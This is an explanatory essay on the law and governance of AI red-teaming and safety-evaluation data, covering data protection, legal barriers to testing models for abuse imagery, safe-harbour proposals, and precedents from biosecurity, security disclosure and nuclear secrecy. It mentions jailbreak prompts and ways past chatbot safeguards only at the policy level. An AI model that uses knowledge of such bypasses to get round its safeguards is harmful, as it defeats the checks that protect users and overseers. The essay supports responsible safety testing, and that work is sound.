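Information about crime has extra protection. Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to process data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control, or where EU or national law permits it with suitable safeguards. The EU has no single permission for researchers, so a team based in Spain and the Netherlands may have to check two sets of national rules. It's also debatable how far Article 10 covers suspicions outside formal proceedings, such as a researcher's own suspicion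 that a forum member is a fraudster.

UK law is clearer on that point, because the Data Protection Act 2018 expressly includes alleged offences. A spreadsheet that marks a traceable forum member as a fraudster would probably count. But two of the Act's specific permissions are useful here. One covers research in the public interest that needs the data. The other covers information that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves, which might include a fraudster's boast on an open forum but not his claim that somebody else was involved.

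The research must need the data, and this requirement is awkward for testers because they can often write their own questions instead. A tester who stored 100,000 posts with usernames attached may find it hard to explain why. Both sets of rules call for safeguards, such as collecting no more than necessary and replacing names with codes.

In return, researchers can keep data for longer than the original purpose required, and they don't have to inform each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This second exemption matters a great deal for research on pseudonymous forums. But UK researchers can't rely on the research rules if their work is likely to cause someone substantial distress, or if they use it to make decisions about particular people. A researcher who passes a member's details to the police would need a separate legal basis.

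Companies may be able to use the UK research rules too. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines scientific research to include commercial work, provided it can reasonably be described as scientific. A published safety evaluation would fit this definition more easily than a private product test.

### Prompting a model

For most subjects, the main obstacle to prompting a model is its owner's rules. A company's terms of service may forbid harmful requests, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts or taking legal action. Researchers who run a downloaded model on their own computers avoid the risk of account closure.

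Child abuse images are the exception, because the test itself creates the illegal material. A tester can lawfully study malware that a model writes for him, at least under the federal laws discussed above, but if he asks for an abuse image and gets one, he may have committed a serious crime. He will also accumulate more of these images as he gets better at finding the model's weaknesses. With three runs on each of 20 models, he could exceed the American limit of two images in minutes.

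The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress couldn't ban all sexual images of imaginary children. But federal law still forbids obscene ones and images altered to show an identifiable child, and a tester can't know in advance which kind an AI model will produce.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, argues that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this frightens companies away from testing. She made the argument in a January 2026 *New York Times* article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced sexualised images of people without their consent. She proposes a federal safe harbour, a law that would protect companies from prosecution if they test responsibly.

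British testers had the same difficulty. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office accepted that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce these images, or faced significant legal risk if they did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that most companies had relied on indirect, imperfect methods instead.

The government announced a remedy in November 2025, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June. These sections let a minister create defences for people the government has authorised to test whether a technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of, prohibited material".

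However, these sections only let ministers create the defences through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers don't appear to have made any by early October 2026, so for now a British tester is in much the same position as before.

The definition of prohibited material covers more than the images the announcement focuses on. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with AI models made to produce child abuse images. In a letter to another peer, *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, the minister Lord Hanson explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and models that give advice on grooming. The Act's list of offences includes possessing a written guide to abusing children, so ministers could authorise tests of chatbots that produce only text.

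It's less clear whether an authorised tester could keep a guide from a darknet forum as an answer key. The Act covers activities "in connection with" testing, which might be broad enough to include this, but the government could forbid it through the conditions it attaches to an authorisation. The list contains no terrorism offences, so a tester with a bomb-making manual would still need the reasonable excuse defence in section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000.

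The Act also makes it a crime to possess, adapt or supply an AI model optimised to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Downloading such a model to see what it can do could therefore be a crime, although this was a sensible way to investigate WormGPT. The planned defence could cover this too, but again only for authorised testers.

### Should testers have a safe harbour?

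Safe harbour proposals differ in what they would protect testers from. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies in March 2024 to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or close their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed their open letter, and that companies' rules still stopped researchers from using jailbreak prompts to look for national security threats.

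A promise like this would help with malware, fraud and most other subjects, but not with child abuse images, because a company can waive its own right to sue but can't exempt anyone from criminal law. That takes legislation, which is why Pfefferkorn addresses Congress. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes similar protection in state law. Testers may need both, because a federal law alone might leave them exposed to state prosecutors.

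Copyright law has been a smaller obstacle. US law forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, and some researchers feared that this covered jailbreak prompts. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Copyright Office clarified that common research techniques don't break this rule. However, the Office didn't grant the specific exemption that researchers had wanted.

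Pfefferkorn compares her proposal with a 2022 Justice Department policy that protects security researchers who act in good faith. According to Newser's summary, she argues that the government acted only after major Russian hacks and shouldn't wait for a disaster again. The comparison is useful but imperfect. The 2022 policy concerns whom federal prosecutors should charge, and a later administration could withdraw it. Also, a security researcher who finds a hole in a website can simply describe it, whereas a successful test of whether a model will produce abuse images creates more of them, some of which may resemble real children.

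The UK authorises testers in advance, so that an offender caught with images can't claim afterwards that they were for research. However, AISI expects only a small number of organisations to get permission. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities like the IWF as candidates, but an independent academic who wanted to check a developer's claims might have trouble getting approval.

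Authorised testers might also be careless, so the Home Office sought a power to fine those who break their conditions. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A minister promised rigorous oversight and mandatory safeguards in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Those safeguards will matter more than the wording of the defence because they will determine how long testers can keep an image and who sees it.

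Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the UK plan but argued that testing should be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Legal permission may lead companies to start testing if they had avoided it for fear of prosecution, but companies that didn't want to know the results or pay for the tests could still avoid it.

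## How have other fields handled dangerous knowledge?

Other fields have mostly handled dangerous knowledge by reviewing risky work before it starts, limiting who sees the details, or delaying publication until someone fixes the problem. These rules work best when few people have the knowledge or when there is something to fix. Posts on criminal forums are usually already public, and many describe things that nobody can fix, so testers can't simply copy another field's rules.

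### Biologists and risky experiments

In 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked biologists to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the organisms they created could spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, while a few should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the work turned out to be safer than people had feared.

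The guidelines have lasted about 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces bureaucracy for low-risk research. NIH is taking comments until 19 October.

Asilomar is a weaker precedent for test data than its fame suggests. The participants were worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, and their agreement covered laboratory work but not publication.

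Deliberate misuse became a more pressing concern after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. In 2004, the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink report after its chairman, Gerald Fink. The report dealt with "dual-use" research, which has a good purpose but could also help someone do harm. It recommended that experts review seven kinds of experiment in advance. It also recommended leaving publication decisions to scientists and journals, with advice from a new national board. The government created the board but gave it no power to block papers.

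### The bird flu papers

The board's hardest case came in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, and had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

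Health officials and flu researchers had good reasons to want the missing details, but nobody had a workable system for deciding who should get the full papers and delivering them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing everything after a delay. In March, the American board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

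No known attack has used either paper, but this is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, since such attacks are rare. The review came too late. The teams had finished the experiments, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. By then the board could only choose between censoring finished research and releasing it. A tester who promises to share a dangerous answer key with "qualified researchers" could end up in a similar position if he hasn't decided who qualifies and who will check.

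### What American biologists may do now

The US government issued its first policy on dual-use research in March 2012, the same week the board changed its mind. Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017, and a May 2024 policy was meant to replace them all. It required researchers and their institutions to identify risky work and plan how to reduce the danger. COGR, an association of American research universities, complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments needing review and creates substantial new burdens.

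That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven appeared in the Fink report.

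Researchers whose work might fall under the ban must submit a plan to an independent review body before receiving federal money. The reviewers may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is safe. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Most of this system doesn't exist yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies have until 18 October (90 days) to set up the review body and until 17 November (120 days) to publish guidance, although the policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another. The projects NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it has its own requirements in place. As of early October 2026, the main rule in practice therefore seems to be the 2025 suspension.

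Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy also relies heavily on judgement, because reviewers have to decide whether experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood", which two careful committees could interpret differently.

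The policy would have little effect on someone who writes biology questions for a chatbot. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern is involved. Fifteen years after the bird flu dispute, American policy still controls experiments much more tightly than publication. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and journals "could consider" stricter reviews.

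### Grading biological data by danger

A more direct precedent for test data is a proposal to control biological data before anyone trains an AI model on it. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, traced the proposal to a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) argued for it in *Science*, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five "biosecurity data levels".

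Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The levels then rise with how much the data might help a model learn about dangerous properties of viruses, up to data on changes that could make a pandemic virus worse. The controls rise too:

| Level | Main condition for access |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | Proof of identity |
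| 3 | Approval for the particular use |
| 4 | Screening of the person beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check could leave. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records.

There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain virus data, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and its predictions about them improved. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels depend on an assumption about which data give a model which skills. Several models already predict how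 well viruses will thrive from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the proposal restricts most. If that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revising.

The rules would apply only to new data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains that nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic critique, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues want to lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to decide that an outbreak was significant. Scientists released the first genome of the COVID-19 virus about three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, so an exception that waited for the declaration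 would have come too late.

Others would control the tools instead of the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello to set the level of access to each biological AI tool according to its risk. They made the proposal for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biosecurity programme. Both approaches are still proposals, so there is no record of how well they work.

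### Flaws that somebody can fix

Computer security has much more experience with releasing dangerous information on purpose. In the 1990s, researchers who privately told a company about a flaw in its software often got no reply. Some started publishing full details immediately to force companies to act, which also helped attackers.

Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, sets a deadline, and publishes once the company has fixed the flaw or the deadline has passed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. The team reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days to 52 in the three years to 2021. Other things may have helped, but a deadline gives companies an obvious reason to hurry.

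A fix protects only the people who install it. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, hadn't installed the update.

Malware samples need a different rule, because the people who build defences need the malware itself. Antivirus companies have long exchanged samples through private networks of people who know each other. In 2012, researchers at North Carolina State University similarly began sharing about 1,200 malicious Android apps with people whose identities they had checked. They stopped at the end of 2015, when the students involved had graduated and the project was short of resources.

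A gated dataset needs someone to read applications for as long as the data are useful, which may be longer than a grant or a doctorate lasts. Restricting access to malware may also do little to keep people from getting it, because anyone can download live samples from several public collections. But the restriction does keep the researchers from supplying malware to anyone who asks.

### The hydrogen bomb article

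The strictest rules on dangerous knowledge apply to nuclear weapons. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and the production of their fuel. Lawyers describe this information as "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. It stays restricted until the government decides otherwise.

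In 1979, a small American magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the explanation together from published sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever decided whether a "born secret" rule is compatible with the right to free speech.

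The government had a reasonable point about Morland's method, since public facts can become more dangerous when someone combines them. But the court case made his article famous, much as the ban on *Spycatcher* did for that book. The case also couldn't stop someone else from repeating his work.

It's hard to tell how much nuclear secrecy has achieved. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies, and other countries followed. Bomb-makers also need uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and governments can watch for people trying to obtain or produce them, but someone who learns a new way to defraud pensioners may need only a telephone.

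### Restricted archives and image fingerprints

Research on extremism is closer to the study of criminal forums, because both involve material that its creators have already spread. Many restrictions in extremism research are mainly meant to protect researchers and keep extremists from using archives as a convenient source of material.

In 2008, British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham who had downloaded an al-Qaeda manual from an American government website for his research. They held him for nearly a week and released him without charge. In 2012, Universities UK, which represents the country's universities, recommended that researchers register such projects and keep the material on a secure university server. Police with questions about a file can then ask a named official before arresting a student.

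Jihadology, an archive of jihadist propaganda run by the American researcher Aaron Zelin, was fully public until 2019. Critics, including British officials, worried that terrorists were using it. That year Zelin restricted the most sensitive items to registered users with suitable email addresses, such as those from universities or news organisations. There's no good evidence that this reduced terrorism, and determined supporters can find propaganda elsewhere. But academics can still study the collection, and an ordinary search no longer leads straight to the most sensitive items.

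Child protection organisations go further by sharing information about illegal images without sharing the images themselves. In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns an image into a hash, or digital fingerprint, that stays similar if someone resizes the picture. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and the Internet Watch Foundation give lists of hashes to technology companies, which can use them to find copies of known images on their services. Matching hashes is now one of the main ways companies detect abuse images.

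Hashes have already helped researchers check AI training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. Without having to look at any of the images himself, he found more than 3,000 entries that he suspected led to abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

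The method can't recognise a picture that nobody has reported. The hashes may also reveal something about the original images. In 2021, the programmer Anish Athalye showed that a neural network could produce blurry reconstructions of images from their PhotoDNA hashes, which is a good reason to restrict the hash lists too.

### Which rules suit criminal material

A tester's choice of rule should depend on whether the information is already public and whether anybody can fix the weakness it describes. A single test may contain several kinds of material and need more than one rule:

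| Material in the test | Already public? | Can somebody fix the weakness? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rewritten question from an open forum | Yes, in substance | There may be nothing to fix | Normal publication |
| A fault in a ticket machine | Sometimes | Yes, the tram company | Coordinated disclosure |
| A way past a chatbot's safeguards | Sometimes | Yes, if the developer runs the model | Coordinated disclosure |
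| A forum guide with an expert's corrections | Only the uncorrected version | Often not | Vetted sharing or a restricted archive |
| An illegal image | Criminals may have copies | No | Hashes, with the file left to authorised bodies |

Coordinated disclosure works for the ticket machine because the deadline encourages the tram company to act. With a recipe for poison, there is no company to notify and no update that would stop it from working. A 90-day deadline would only delay the harm by 90 days, unless doctors or the police could use the time to prepare.

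Many scams fall between these cases. A bank can change a form that fraudsters exploit, but no similar fix can stop lonely people from trusting a charming stranger. A tester who finds a script for that kind of scam should tell the organisations that could warn potential victims, but a warning doesn't make the full script safe to publish.

Weaknesses in AI models vary in the same way. A company that runs its own chatbot can change it for every user overnight, but a developer can't change copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The same jailbreak prompt may also work on several companies' models, so telling only one company would leave the others exposed.

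Rules that depend on secrecy need more adjustment. When the bird flu papers came up for review, only a few people knew the methods, so withholding them might have worked for a while. A guide on an open forum may have thousands of readers before a tester finds it, and withholding the tester's copy would not stop them from using it. A guide on a closed forum with 50 members is more like the bird flu methods, and the tester should treat it more cautiously.

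The most useful idea in the biosecurity proposal is therefore its focus on new data. For testers, the new data are what they add to the forum's material, such as an expert's corrections. Testers can still control these additions, so protecting them is more useful than hiding a question that any forum member could ask.

Biology's practice of reviewing work in advance transfers well to almost any test. Before collecting anything, testers can easily ask what the finished test will contain and who will be able to see it. If it would contain a corrected bomb-making manual, they can switch to proxy questions before creating one.

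### What AI organisations have adopted

AI organisations have begun to write rules of their own, mainly for biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) comes closest to covering test data. It sorts information about an evaluation by who should see it. The Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The public should get the research question, the general method, the main results and the study's limitations. Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers can also see full threat models and detailed methods. Private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model should go only to people who need them to make a decision, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

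The guidance treats weaknesses and datasets differently after that. A weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. The restriction on a private dataset has no such time limit, although a footnote allows evaluators to share one with trusted colleagues in some cases. These rules fit the difference between a flaw and a recipe quite well.

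The Forum doesn't mention material from criminal forums. If a tester applied its tiers to such material, an answer key with an expert's corrections would belong in the most private tier. A detailed threat model would go only to trusted experts, even if it drew only on public posts. That seems too strict for fare-dodging or spam, where the worst outcome is much less serious than an epidemic. The Forum suggests that secrecy about threat models should depend on the threat's severity.

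The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement ten days after publishing the tiers. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it publishes its own material on biological threats only after experts have reviewed it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, keeps more of its work private than the Forum's tiers would require. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* says the institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* adds that it also withholds work because the results often contain sensitive material.

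These reasons lead to different rules. If an institute worries that developers will train their models to pass, it has to hide even harmless questions, but it can publish them when it retires the test. It has to keep answers that would help a criminal secret even after that. To be more open, an institute could say which reason applies to each part of a test.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* describes the institute's first public analysis of trends, which drew on two years of testing. Readers can see from these trends whether models are becoming more capable, but they can't check a particular question or answer.

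Academic conferences, by contrast, assume that researchers should share their materials. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX, an American computing association, required authors to share their data and code openly or explain what they had left out. It also required each final paper to include an ethics appendix, normally with an analysis of everyone the research could affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), written to help with this analysis, warns that publishing research can itself cause harm by revealing tools or methods to attackers.

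In its call for papers for the 2027 conference, USENIX states that authors should address ethical questions before they do the research. This is the lesson of the bird flu papers, but a reviewer who sees only a finished paper may struggle to tell whether the authors considered ethics at the start or just before the deadline.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied the ethics rules at the four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers. Some interviewees complained that the rules were complicated and changed from year to year. Several feared that too many rules would encourage people to treat ethics as a formality, for instance by having a language model write the ethics section.

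### Favouring insiders

Restricted access tends to favour well-connected people. An independent researcher in Lagos may have no university email address and nobody to vouch for him, even if he knows more about the local scams than anyone who gets approved.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe an example from biology, the NIH committees that control access to people's genetic data. The committees can take months to answer requests, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research the committee dislikes. Applicants have little or no chance to appeal.

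The proposed remedies are a guaranteed deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone neutral. A tester could adopt both with fairly little effort by promising an answer within 30 days and asking a colleague at another institution to hear appeals. He could also publish his criteria and report how many applications he rejected, which would let outsiders notice if everyone he approved came from the same few universities.

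These measures wouldn't verify who someone is. *BioTIER* (2026), a refusal test for biology, recommends giving verified scientists access to some content that a model would refuse to give the public, if their institutions supervise them. It also notes that nobody has systematically deployed this kind of verification for AI and biosecurity. Independent researchers have no such institution, so they might need a university or charity to sponsor their applications.

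### Blocking replication

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claim that its model is harmless, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Some of the experts it consulted think companies should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, partly because outsiders need to scrutinize such a claim and partly because the disclosure should reveal less dangerous information.

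Much of the information outsiders need isn't dangerous, though. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined reports on three leading models from the spring of 2025. OpenAI had reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as an older model, o1, using a version where the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers used a harder version, where the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used but hadn't warned readers that it might hide an improvement, though a one-sentence warning wouldn't have given criminals any useful information.

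A company can let a few outsiders see even the parts that really are dangerous. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a review by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. SecureBio describes it as the first external review of its kind. Such a review is weaker than replication, because the reviewers check the work instead of repeating it, and readers have to trust them. But the reviewers can at least say whether the hidden evidence supports the public conclusion.

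### Weak enforcement

Many of these rules are weakly enforced. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers, for example, are only guidance. They recommend that reports on question-based tests include one example question, with any dangerous details removed. Reed and colleagues examined three reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in the months after the guidance came out. They found no example questions in any of them, although all three companies belong to the Forum.

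American biology policy has penalties, but they mostly concern federal funding. Laboratories that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a long-standing fault and want rules that bind every scientist, with a neutral body to enforce them. They also think self-regulation alone is probably inappropriate for the riskiest pathogen data, because scientists and their funders aren't objective enough about their own work.

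A law that binds everyone also has problems. The Restricted Data rules applied to everyone in America and still didn't keep Morland's and Hansen's work out of print. A broad law on test data could also deter careful researchers, while the forum members who wrote the original guides ignored it. For fraud and most cybercrime, where the material is already public, such a law would probably hinder testing more than crime.

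Some organisations can apply narrower forms of pressure. A conference can reject a paper, a funder can ask for a data plan before it pays, and the owner of a gated dataset can cut off someone who breaks the agreement. These measures work only on people who want something from the organisation. A company that tests its own model in private and publishes nothing may not want anything from these organisations. Before buying access to the model, its customers could still ask for an outside review of how the company stores dangerous material.
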